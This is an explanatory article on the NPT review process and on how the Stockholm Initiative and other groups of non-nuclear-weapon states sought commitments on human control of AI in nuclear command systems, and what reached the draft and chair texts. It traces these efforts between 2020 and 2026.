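# How the Stockholm Initiative and other non-nuclear-weapon states pressed for language on AI risk in the NPT review process

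## How does the NPT review process work, and what is the Stockholm Initiative?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement on which states may have nuclear weapons and what those states owe the others. Its parties normally hold a conference every five years to review it. Since 2020, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, has used these meetings to ask the nuclear powers to reduce the dangers that new technologies, including artificial intelligence, add to nuclear weapons. How much the group achieved depends partly on what kind of document included its wording and who had to agree to that document.

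### The bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the *Text of the Treaty* published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, so a country that built nuclear weapons later, as India and Pakistan did, could join only by giving them up. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 191 states have joined. That number could fall, as Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

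The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the exchange between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states as a "grand bargain" in its *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II never to acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency on their civilian nuclear activities. In return, Article IV protects their right to nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The promise to disarm has no fixed deadline, numerical targets or inspectors, and much of the argument at review conferences returns to it.

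AI does not fit easily into this bargain. Apart from the ban on handing weapons to others, the treaty has no rules on how a nuclear-weapon state runs its nuclear forces, and an amendment would need the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states. The Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025) itself acknowledges that managing such technologies "is not a direct implementation of article VI", though it can support that article. Within the NPT, a commitment on AI would therefore realistically have to go in a text produced by the review process.

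### The review cycle and the consensus rule

Article VIII provides for the reviews, but Hartwell and Spilman of the London think tank BASIC point out in *The False Binary* (2026) that it gives no guidance on what, if anything, the conference should write down. Since extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the parties have customarily aimed for a single document that assesses the past five years and sets out steps for the next five.

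A Preparatory Committee met in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to prepare for the 2026 review conference. The pandemic had delayed the conference due in 2020 until August 2022 (hence the "2020" in its document numbers), and the parties then shortened the next cycle, as the United Nations' *Background* page explains. The conference lasts four weeks. It opens with a general debate, and delegates then negotiate in three Main Committees, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a guide by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. Main Committee I handles disarmament, so arguments about AI in nuclear forces belong there.

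The rules allow the conference to vote, but only after it has tried to reach consensus. Rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls for "every effort" at consensus. If that fails, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and tries again to reach consensus. A text can then pass with a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided this includes a majority of all the states taking part. In practice, every conference has sought to adopt its final document by consensus, probably because a document adopted over the objections of the United States or Russia would have little influence on the states whose conduct it concerns.

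The parties rarely agree on a final document because it requires consensus. By Hartwell and Spilman's count, they did so in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), counts only the 2000 document as a comprehensive agreement without caveats. In 2010, for instance, the parties reached consensus on the plan for the future, but the review of the past was issued as the president's own reflections. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed outcome, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) records. Because consensus must cover the whole document, an unresolved dispute about Iran, for example, can block a paragraph on AI to which nobody objects.

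### What each kind of text is worth

The texts that come out of this process differ greatly in weight. From lightest to heaviest:

1. Working papers. A state or a group submits one to a meeting. It records what its authors want and binds nobody, however many governments sign.
2. Chairs' summaries and recommendations. The diplomat who presides over a Preparatory Committee session can issue these on personal authority. In the NPT Preparatory Committee's *主席的总结* (2024), the Chinese edition of that year's chair's summary, the chair warned in the first paragraph that the document was neither agreed language nor a reflection of consensus.
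3. Draft outcomes. At a Review Conference the presiding diplomats circulate drafts and revise them as delegations object, so a line that survives to the last version has met a harder test than a line in a summary. If the parties do not adopt the draft, though, it has "no formal legal or political status", as Paul and Ingram put it in *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* (2023), and nobody can cite it as proof that a state agreed.
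4. Adopted outcomes. These commit the parties, but only politically. Hartwell and Spilman note that most states, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, do not regard them as legally binding. Several nuclear-weapon states disavowed the "13 practical steps" on disarmament of 2000 at the very next conference.

Paul and Ingram nevertheless treat the unadopted 2022 draft as the best evidence of where consensus may lie. That seems fair, but governments often accept a document containing parts they dislike for the sake of the whole package, and keep open the option of ignoring those parts later. A sentence that stayed in the draft may therefore have had real support, or governments may only have tolerated it.

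A conference without a substantive outcome can still make procedural decisions. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on improving the review process. *Previous Conferences* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) gives the group's mandate.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

The requests about AI mostly concern nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

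Warning of an attack comes from satellites and other sensors that detect missile launches, and from the people who judge whether a signal is real. AI could sort the sensor data and flag possible attacks, but it could also make mistakes. The Initiative's 2025 paper lists design flaws and biases in data or algorithms among the possible causes. Hackers could also cause a false alarm by falsifying the signals, so that leaders perceive an "imminent attack" where none exists.

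A political leader makes the decision and may have only minutes to do so. AI could advise the leader by estimating what the opponent intends or ranking the available responses. At the extreme, it could make the decision instead of the leader.

The order then has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews. AI could route messages through damaged networks or help match weapons to targets. Automation here could also remove people who might have questioned the order.

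A pledge that humans will decide covers the middle of the chain, but not the case where a leader decides freely based on a machine's mistaken warning. The NPT texts use the phrase "human control" without defining how much of the chain it covers.

Nobody in these debates has measured how large the danger from AI is. At the 2025 preparatory session, Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" from AI in command systems, and Brazil argued that it raises the chance of nuclear use, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. The Initiative's paper lists things that could happen but gives no cases or figures to support them. That is a reasonable basis for precaution, but a sceptical government could easily disagree.

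Diplomats usually group AI with cyber capabilities, space technologies and new delivery systems as "emerging technologies". They treat proposals about it as part of nuclear risk reduction, meaning measures to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely, whether by intent, accident, misjudgement or unauthorised action. Opatowski reviewed more than 100 official documents for *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a UNIDIR compendium, and found no common understanding of the term. Some states regard risk reduction as interim work that can prepare for disarmament. Others, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, have voiced concern that it will distract from disarmament or replace it. States can therefore resist a proposal on AI even when they don't object to its content.

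### The Stockholm Initiative

Sweden started the group. In April 2019 it submitted a working paper on "stepping stones", modest measures that could build trust and unblock disarmament diplomacy. Margot Wallström, then Sweden's foreign minister, announced the initiative at that spring's preparatory session, and on 11 June ministers and other senior officials from 16 non-nuclear-weapon states met in Stockholm, as Taheran reported in *Officials Urge Disarmament 'Stepping Stones'* (2019). In the Stockholm Ministerial Meeting's *Ministerial declaration* (2019), they promised an "ambitious yet realistic" approach and stressed the need to work with the nuclear-weapon states. They did not mention AI, and the closest they came was a line about new capabilities "spurred on by new technology".

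The ministers adopted a list of stepping stones in Berlin in February 2020 and a package on nuclear risks in 2021, according to the Government of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament*. Sweden and Germany co-chaired the December 2021 meeting (Stockholm Initiative, 2021), but other members do much of the work. The Swiss foreign ministry led the paper on risk reduction. Canada delivered the joint statement at the 2023 preparatory session (Stockholm Initiative, 2023), Spain delivered the one in 2025, and Norway delivered the one at the 2026 conference.

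Some members of the Stockholm Initiative rely on the US "nuclear umbrella", a promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, while others have no such protection. The balance has shifted toward members under the umbrella since 2019, because Finland and Sweden joined NATO and because Indonesia and New Zealand, still members in December 2021, no longer appeared on the membership list by July 2023.

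| | June 2019 (16 members) | 2026 (14 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Under US nuclear protection | Canada, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain | Canada, Finland, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden |
| Not under it | Argentina, Ethiopia, Finland, Indonesia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland | Argentina, Ethiopia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Switzerland |

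The mixed membership helps the group reach governments on both sides. Germany and Japan can raise nuclear policy with Washington as allies protected by it, while Jordan and Ethiopia can take the same proposal to governments that distrust ideas from the United States and its allies. Paul and Ingram add that the Initiative worked at the level of foreign ministers and approached the nuclear-weapon states with offers of dialogue. At a roundtable held for their report, representatives of nuclear-weapon states credited it with helping to restore an atmosphere of open cooperation. This is friendly evidence from unnamed officials at a closed meeting, and Paul and Ingram had themselves dealt with officials throughout the Initiative's development. They also limit the success to "some" of the five nuclear-weapon states.

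The same mix limits what the group can ask for. A government that counts on American nuclear weapons for its defence is unlikely to sign a demand that the United States give them up soon. The group also cannot unite behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which other non-nuclear-weapon states negotiated in 2017 and the nuclear-weapon states reject. From the start, some disarmament advocates saw the Initiative as a distraction from that treaty. When the ministers met in December 2021, Xanthe Hall of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War complained in a comment published by Pressenza that they had not even acknowledged the treaty's existence.

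Russia's invasion of Ukraine also strained the group. Most members wanted to condemn it in their opening statement to the 2022 conference. Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan thought this was incompatible with neutrality between the nuclear powers, and the statement went ahead without their names. Some of the roundtable participants also thought that Sweden and Finland's membership of NATO had harmed the group's credibility with Russia, China and many non-aligned states. Members of the Initiative generally did not share the view that it was no longer useful in dealing with Russia.

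These limits help explain why AI suits the group. A request to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions does not question deterrence, so both American allies and non-allies can sign it. All fourteen members sponsored the 2025 paper on emerging technologies, but Argentina is not listed as a sponsor of the Stockholm Initiative's *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025), which concerns promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

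### The other groups

The Non-Aligned Movement is a large bloc of mostly developing states outside the main military alliances. Indonesia spoke for it at the 2026 conference, according to a United Nations transcript. The movement's size gives it leverage. In 1995, the nuclear powers wanted to extend the NPT indefinitely, and the movement's members used that to advance a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

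The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) presses the nuclear-weapon states harder on disarmament and played a critical part in the 2000 agreement. Brazil spoke for the coalition in 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* shows.

The Vienna Group of Ten, which despite its name has eleven members, focuses on more technical matters such as the nuclear test ban, inspections, export controls and nuclear safety. The group's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) covers these subjects.

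Ten states, including Australia and Japan, formed the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (NPDI) in September 2010 to promote the results of that year's Review Conference, according to NTI's *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (NPDI)*. It has since grown to twelve members. The Simons Foundation's *Le Canada se doit de piloter le sauvetage du Traité de non-prolifération* (2026) lists Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands as members of both the NPDI and the Stockholm Initiative. Canada and the Netherlands also belong to the Vienna Group. Similar wording in papers from several groups can therefore reflect the views of the same few governments more than a broad demand.

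## What did they ask the nuclear-weapon states to do about AI?

The Stockholm Initiative's requests became much more specific. In 2020 the group did not mention AI by name. By April 2025 it was asking the five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, to stay out of other states' command systems, to report regularly on what they were doing about new technologies, and to carry out independent reviews of their own systems. It did not ask them to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

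### From stepping stones to human control

Fifteen members submitted the 22 stepping stones to the NPT in March 2020 as *Stepping stones for advancing nuclear disarmament* (2020). One of them called for a "structured dialogue" on nuclear risks, covering, among other things, longer decision times in a crisis and vulnerabilities that could come from "disruptive technologies and cyber threats, e.g. on command and control". That description includes AI, but also many other things. The members listed things for states "to engage in" or "to discuss" and invited governments to take them up, without using "shall" or even "should". They addressed this request to "Nuclear Possessor States", which includes countries such as India and Pakistan that have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. In later papers, the group directed its requests on AI either at the five nuclear-weapon states or at states in general.

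AI first appeared by name in the Stockholm Initiative's *A Nuclear Risk Reduction Package* (May 2021). The group proposed that the Review Conference "encourage" the five nuclear-weapon states to do more work on nuclear risks, "for instance in a working group", and suggested four sets of topics. The third covered ways to make new technologies less likely to create or worsen nuclear risks, and named AI in parentheses alongside cyber capabilities and machine learning. A later paragraph listed AI as a subject for more research and dialogue. Even if the conference had adopted the whole proposal, the five states could have declined to set up the working group, or set it up and never discussed AI.

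The Stockholm Initiative revised its package on 12 August 2022, in the middle of the conference. The passages on AI in the revised version, *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), are almost unchanged. Both versions are more ambitious about follow-up, proposing that risk reduction become a standing item in the review cycle. Diplomats from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states would jointly lead discussions between the formal sessions and report back, and governments would cover the subject in their national reports. None of these proposals was specific to AI, but they would have given the non-nuclear-weapon states a regular occasion to ask about it.

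The Stockholm Initiative's *Stepping up efforts* (2024) drew most of its proposals from the 2020 list. The members asked the nuclear-weapon states for hotlines and risk reduction centres. In the next sentence, they asked "all States" to hold a structured dialogue about how disruptive technologies, including AI, affect nuclear risks and strategic stability. AI was no longer in brackets, but the request was no longer directed at particular states and applied equally to Jordan and the United States.

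The 2025 paper was the first that the group devoted to emerging technologies. In it the Stockholm Initiative made four requests that go beyond dialogue:

- **Human control.** The nuclear-weapon states "should commit or reaffirm their commitment" to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- **No interference.** They should commit not to attack or interfere with the nuclear command, control and communications systems of other states.
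- **Reporting.** All parties, and the five in particular, should regularly report the concrete steps they are taking or planning to reduce risks from emerging technologies.
- **Fail-safe reviews.** The group "encouraged" each of the five to hold an independent review of whether its weapons and related systems are safe, secure and reliable, unless it had already held one.

The group also encouraged the five to discuss their command systems, both among themselves in their regular consultations (the "P5 Process") and with the non-nuclear-weapon states. The aim was to reach a common understanding of how new technologies might affect these systems and to identify measures "through a common framework".

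In diplomatic drafting, "should" is firmer than "encouraged", though both are much weaker than a legal "shall". The group used "encouraged" for the independent reviews, which are probably the most intrusive of the four requests because someone outside the chain of command would have to examine how it works.

The paper's wording on human control varies. In the analysis of risks, the members wrote that decisions on deploying or using nuclear weapons "must always remain with humans". They also suggested a joint commitment covering decisions that "could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon". The recommendation is the narrowest of the three versions and covers only decisions to use the weapons.

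Winning support for a request to keep AI out of command systems altogether would have been difficult. Bailey Schiff and Diya Ashtakala of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in a January 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network that the United States, Russia and China had already integrated elements of the military technologies under debate, which include hypersonic missiles and AI in command systems. The Initiative's members had also said since 2021 that some new technologies might lower nuclear risks.

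### How many states supported the requests?

Twenty states backed the package in May 2021, 31 backed the revised version in August 2022, and 14 sponsored the 2025 paper. The lower number in 2025 does not show a collapse in support, because that paper came from "the members of the Stockholm Initiative", and all fourteen members signed it. The 2021 paper carried a note inviting other parties to co-sponsor it, and by 2022 almost half of the supporters came from outside the Initiative, among them Australia, Bolivia, the Philippines and Thailand.

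In 2022, 31 governments supported a package in which AI was one possible topic for a possible working group. It is unknown how many of them would also have signed the request for human control. The 2020 stepping stones, which do not name AI, had the most backers, with 15 sponsors and 19 further supporters.

### What the nuclear-weapon states had already offered

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already said something close to what the group wanted. In the same paragraph as its request, the Stockholm Initiative welcomed two earlier statements. In a joint paper for the 2022 Review Conference, the United States, the United Kingdom and France reaffirmed that humans would stay involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the United States and China pledged to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human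 control.

Russia was not a party to either statement. This probably explains the phrase "commit or reaffirm", since Russia would have to make a commitment that the other four states could reaffirm. In addition to the existing statements, the group wanted a single promise from all five states to the other parties of the NPT.

Repeating earlier statements in an NPT outcome would also have had some value. Both American statements came from the Biden administration, which had left office three months before the Initiative submitted its paper. A new government can drop its predecessor's statement without having to explain why. It could also ignore an NPT outcome, which is only politically binding, but 190 other parties could then quote the text back at it.

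### An example: the false alarm

Suppose a nuclear-weapon state uses AI to sort the data from its early-warning satellites. The software misclassifies reflected sunlight as several missile launches. The duty officers cannot see how it reached this result, and they pass the warning on. The head of state has a few minutes to hear the generals' advice and decide how to respond.

| What the Initiative asked for in 2025 | Does this case meet the request? |
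|---|---|
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes, whether the leader waits or launches |
| No interference with other states' command systems | Yes, because the error arose in the state's own software. If a rival had fed it false data, no |
| Regular reports on reducing technological risks | Only if the state had reported such steps. The group did not say how detailed a report must be |
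| An independent fail-safe review | Only if the state had held one. Good reviewers might have found the fault in advance |

A leader who launches in response to the false alarm has therefore kept the promise of human control. The promise still matters because a person can doubt an alarm and wait, which a system that fires automatically would not do.

The three-power statement of 2022 covers earlier steps in the process. A warning of attack is surely "critical to informing" the decision, so humans would have to be involved in producing it. But requiring only involvement is a weak safeguard, since the duty officers in the example were involved and had no way to check what they passed on. The Initiative's broader phrase about decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use might also cover the software's classification of the signal, but the group left that phrase out of its recommendations.

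The leader in this example mostly needs time. With an hour instead of a few minutes, the staff could compare the satellite data with radar and see that nothing had arrived. Longer decision times were among the 2020 stepping stones but are missing from the 2025 paper. Other groups kept asking for them, often in papers with very little about AI.

### What other groups asked for

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and eight other states submitted *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2024). They wrote that automation and AI had already raised the potential for error and rapid escalation. They asked states to give up launch-on-warning (plans to fire before incoming missiles land), lower the alert level of their forces, and protect command systems against cyber threats, but they did not ask for human control. They drew most of their list from a UN working group's 2016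 report, which may be why none of the measures was written with AI in mind. In the false-alarm case, however, ending launch-on-warning would help more than any of the Initiative's four requests.

The New Agenda Coalition's *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024) twice mentions AI as a source of additional risk but does not ask the nuclear-weapon states to do anything about it. The coalition called on Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert immediately. It also asked the nuclear-weapon states to declassify records of past "close calls". Those records would supply some of the evidence on false alarms that the debate about AI lacks.

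Three nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, joined fourteen other governments, nine of them members of the Stockholm Initiative, in submitting *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025). The paper appeared five days after the Initiative's and does not name AI. On technology, the sponsors proposed only that states should better understand the "vulnerabilities and opportunities" of disruptive new technologies, through a dialogue that includes non-nuclear-weapon states. The paper does not mention human involvement, but the three powers had accepted it in 2022, so the omission is little proof that they opposed it. The text may have stayed general because it had to suit Brazil and Ireland as well as the United States. The sponsors also asked for "all possible steps" towards procedures that allow more time for decisions, the request most relevant to a false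 alarm. UNODA's list of early working papers for the 2026 conference includes a paper with the same title from "Multiple States".

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (NPDI), a separate group of twelve states that shares four members with the Stockholm Initiative, submitted working paper 32 of March 2026, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*. The paper lists eleven subjects for practical work on nuclear risks. One is to minimise vulnerabilities related to "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". This is close to the stepping stone of 2020, and the paper mentions neither AI nor human control. The four shared members had asked for human control in April 2025 but signed something much vaguer eleven months later. They were probably not retreating, since the NPDI explained that it had based most of the paper on its own earlier ones.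 The 2025 paper appears to remain the Stockholm Initiative's fullest written request on AI.

Some governments also raised the issue outside the NPT. In October 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN, 2025). The Assembly passed it on 1 December, according to ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). On 4 December 2026, at a meeting that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted, the 75 states in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on those countries to keep their weapons under human control, as Lederer reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026). The appeal shows that states that want to abolish nuclear weapons are asking for human control, as well as countries protected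 by American ones.

### Does risk reduction displace disarmament?

In its 2024 paper, the New Agenda Coalition argued that nuclear risks cannot be managed permanently because nobody controls enough of the variables. Complex systems eventually have accidents, warning systems have a record of false alarms, and nuclear-weapon states have often misread each other's intentions. The coalition also rejects any distinction between "responsible" and "irresponsible" possession of nuclear weapons. A government could use a pledge of human control to present itself as a responsible owner, and then put off the harder work of disarming.

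The coalition counts human judgement among the dangers, because people rely on biases and assumptions and are bad at estimating probabilities in complex systems. If that is right, keeping a human in charge removes a risk that AI would introduce but leaves the existing risk of human error.

The Stockholm Initiative argues that states can reduce risks and disarm at the same time. Its 2024 paper called risk reduction a complement to disarmament and "not a substitute" for it. *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* added that risk reduction is not a prerequisite either, so no government can insist on finishing it before starting to disarm. Brazil and Ireland, both members of the New Agenda Coalition, signed that paper. The coalition wants "strengthened guardrails" until nuclear weapons are gone. The two groups therefore agree that interim measures are needed but differ over which ones deserve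 the effort.

The requests differ most in how much they would require states to change. Russia and the United States would have to change how they operate their forces to take missiles off high alert, while four of the five nuclear-weapon states could repeat a promise of human control without changing anything. The promise is therefore easier to obtain, but obtaining it would not show that the danger had fallen. The coalition fears that states will offer such pledges in place of reductions, which is plausible but unproven, since it did not point to a case where a state had done so.

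In its 2021 and 2022 papers, the Initiative described risk reduction as "part of nuclear disarmament". By 2025, as its caveat about Article VI shows, it claimed only a supporting role for work on emerging technologies. This change partly addresses the coalition's concern, since no nuclear-weapon state could cite the 2025 paper to claim that a pledge on AI counts towards its duty to disarm. It also gives a reluctant government a reason to say that AI does not belong in a document about the treaty.

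### Has the debate neglected the useful applications?

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Schiff and Ashtakala argued that NPT debates dwell on escalation and overlook what new technologies can do for inspections and civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses machine learning to process open-source information and large datasets. American national laboratories use it to trace smuggled nuclear material by comparing unknown samples with an IAEA database. Schiff and Ashtakala proposed that the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Vienna Group of Ten press for a technical dialogue on AI and verification at the 2026 conference. They also wanted a centre to train power plant operators in developing countries. They acknowledged that many of the IAEA's own projects are at an early stage.

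Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, suggested starting discussions with AI's benefits for IAEA inspections, where limited cooperation might be possible. Alvira argued that discussion of AI at NPT meetings had been vague and that talk of AI in nuclear command was likely to provoke resistance.

The complaint applies more to the wider debate than to the Stockholm Initiative, whose 2025 paper Schiff and Ashtakala name as an exception. The members gave six paragraphs there to opportunities and four to risks. They wrote that AI could search satellite and sensor data for signs of undeclared nuclear activity and help IAEA inspectors spot anomalies. They asked all parties, especially the technically advanced ones, to commit to exploring such uses.

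Better inspections would not help the leader in the false-alarm example, though, because the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. A nuclear-weapon state could welcome the use of AI in those inspections and still disclose nothing about the AI in its own warning systems.

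## What reached the chairs' texts between 2022 and 2025?

Very little of what the Stockholm Initiative asked for on AI reached the texts that presiding diplomats wrote between 2022 and 2025. The 2022 draft outcome would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to talk about "emerging technologies", without naming AI. The chair of the 2024 preparatory session named AI, but only when reporting what "some" governments supported. The parties adopted neither text, for reasons unrelated to AI.

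### The 2022 draft

Delegates at the August 2022 Review Conference negotiated the outcome document in parts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists committee drafts from 12 August onward, a first draft of the whole document on 22 August, and two revisions on 25 August, the day before the conference ended.

The United Nations' *Draft Report of Main Committee 1 of the 10th NPT Review Conference* (2022), dated 16 August, has two paragraphs on risk reduction, neither of which mentions emerging technologies. Three days later, the committee merged this draft with one from Subsidiary Body 1, a negotiating group attached to the committee, so the wording on technology may have come from the subsidiary body's draft.

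The United Nations published the last version as a working paper of the conference's president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina. In it, the nuclear-weapon states would have committed to "intensify regular dialogue" among themselves and with the non-nuclear-weapon states. The dialogue was to cover doctrines, arsenals, the causes of international tension, ways to build trust and, last, "the potential implications of emerging technologies". A government could have kept this commitment without discussing AI, since hypersonic missiles also count as an emerging technology.

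An earlier draft probably went further than the final one. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (Williams, 2024) quotes a commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" related to new technologies and cyber capacities, and to refrain from any related actions that could increase nuclear risks. Williams, a nuclear policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes this commitment to the final draft, but that draft's disarmament commitments do not include it, so it most likely comes from an earlier version. If so, the negotiators replaced a promise to reduce vulnerabilities with a promise to hold talks.

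| Text | Who should act | Wording on technology | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Initiative, March 2020 | All states with nuclear weapons | Structured dialogue, including on vulnerabilities from "disruptive technologies and cyber threats" | No |
| Stockholm Initiative, May 2021 and August 2022 | The five nuclear-weapon states | More work, perhaps in a working group, on making new technologies less likely to create or worsen nuclear risks | Yes |
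| Draft sentence that Williams quotes, August 2022 | The five | "Better understand and minimize vulnerabilities"; refrain from actions that could increase risks | No |
| Last draft, August 2022 | The five | Intensify dialogue, including on "the potential implications of emerging technologies" | No |

Other parts of the document were softened too. Burroughs (2022), in *2022 NPT Review Conference*, compared the first full draft with the last one for the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group that favours abolishing nuclear weapons. Under the 22 August draft, the nuclear-weapon states would have given up threatening nuclear use for "military coercion, intimidation and blackmail". Under the final version, they would only have refrained from "inflammatory rhetoric". The final version also dropped a sentence in favour of no-first-use policies and a commitment by the five states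 to a dialogue on a multilateral arms control framework.

Some of the Initiative's non-AI requests did better in the draft. It would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to keep developing procedures that "increase the time available for decision-making", one of the stepping stones of 2020, and to present national reports twice in each review cycle. The chairs of later sessions would have set aside time to discuss those reports. A separate paragraph called on the five to report on their risk reduction commitments, including the dialogue on technology. Had the parties adopted the draft, any non-nuclear-weapon state could have asked at the preparatory sessions what the five had discussed about AI. The five could still have said little, because the draft qualified its risk reduction commitments with the phrase "without prejudice to national security".

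### Why the draft failed

Russia blocked the draft on the last day. According to the Chinese edition of the United Nations record of the closing meeting, the Russian delegate, Belousov, said Russia's main objection was to five paragraphs it considered political, which it had proposed to amend, not delete. He also denied that Russia stood alone, saying that many delegations disliked parts of the text. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* also reports that many states were unhappy with various elements but chose not to oppose consensus.

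Burroughs thinks the obstacle was clearly the wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied. The draft stressed that Ukraine's "competent authorities" should control the plant and referred to Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. Nothing suggests that Russia objected to the words on emerging technologies. It is hard to tell whether Russia accepted them, though, because a government that plans to block the whole document has little reason to fight over a minor clause.

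Analysts thought the commitments were weak. Williams counted 27 references to "technology" in the draft and found only one that dealt with the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear risks or disarmament. Williams complained that this one had "no elaboration on the modalities", meaning that it did not specify who would study the vulnerabilities, in what forum or by when. The criticism applies at least as much to the weaker final wording. Burroughs did not discuss emerging technologies, but took a similar view of the disarmament commitments in general, and concluded that very little in the way of a concrete programme was lost when the conference failed.

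A vague clause can still be useful if someone later fills in the details. Williams proposed that a science and technology working group do this, with one chair from a nuclear-weapon state and one from a non-nuclear-weapon state, such as the United Kingdom and Mexico.

### Did the wording come from the Stockholm Initiative?

The Initiative had been asking for dialogue on technology since 2020, and the sentence that Williams quotes resembles its language, sharing the terms "vulnerabilities", "disruptive technologies" and "cyber". The timing also fits, since the first version of the risk reduction package had been available for fifteen months when the conference opened.

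But these terms were common in NPT diplomacy. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's paper of March 2026 contains the exact phrase in Williams's quotation, "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The Initiative's twelve members drew mostly on their own earlier papers, so they may have supplied the phrase in 2022, but they may also have copied it from the draft afterwards. The published drafts do not settle the question because they do not show which delegation proposed each line.

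The draft's omissions are better evidence of the Initiative's influence than the content it shares with the Initiative's request. By 2022 the distinctive parts of that request were the mention of AI and the proposal for a working group, and neither is in the final text. The Initiative probably helped to make technology a normal subject for such a document, but there is no sign that it got the conference to take up AI in particular.

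Later papers also reused wording from the failed final draft, which had described risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament. The 2025 paper on nuclear conflict that three nuclear-weapon states co-sponsored made both points. Reusing such language saves governments from arguing over how to phrase it. Burroughs had predicted that the draft would become an "important, albeit informal" reference point.

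### The summaries of 2023 and 2024

At the first preparatory session, held in Vienna in 2023, Iran objected to listing the chair's summary among the session's documents. This kept the summary off the official record and left the chair with a paper of personal reflections. These texts are therefore weaker evidence of support among the parties than the 2022 draft, which nearly all of them had been prepared to accept.

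The chair in 2024 was Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, which belongs to the Stockholm Initiative. The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) contains the clearest reference to AI in any of these texts. Rakhmetullin wrote that some parties supported "further work by the nuclear-weapon States on risk reduction measures", partly to limit the potential of "emerging technology, such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities" to multiply nuclear risks. He also reported that some parties wanted debates on deterrence to pay more attention to its dangers, including the "unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies".

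The chair's sentence on AI is closer to the Initiative's 2021 package than to its 2024 paper, because it concerns work by the five nuclear-weapon states rather than a dialogue among all states. It does not mention human control or any specific measure. It also reports an opinion, so even if the parties had adopted the summary, they would only have agreed that some of them held that view.

In a chair's summary, "States parties" without a qualifier suggests that the chair expected no serious dispute. "Many" suggests broad support, "some" suggests less, and "one State party" is usually a polite way to avoid naming a country. Rakhmetullin did not define these labels, and delegates argued about them on the last day of the session (United Nations, *Summary record of the 16th meeting*, 2024).

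The secretariat had circulated a first draft on the evening of 31 July. The conference building was closed the next day, so Rakhmetullin consulted the regional groups separately and sent out a revised version early on 2 August. Egypt complained that this version attributed views on disarmament to only "some" states, where the first draft had presented them more generally, while the section on non-proliferation still referred to "States parties". Austria pointed to a paragraph in which "some States" stood for a single country. China recalled many governments urging the nuclear powers to give up policies of first use, and objected that the draft attributed this to "one State party". That wording remained in the published summary.

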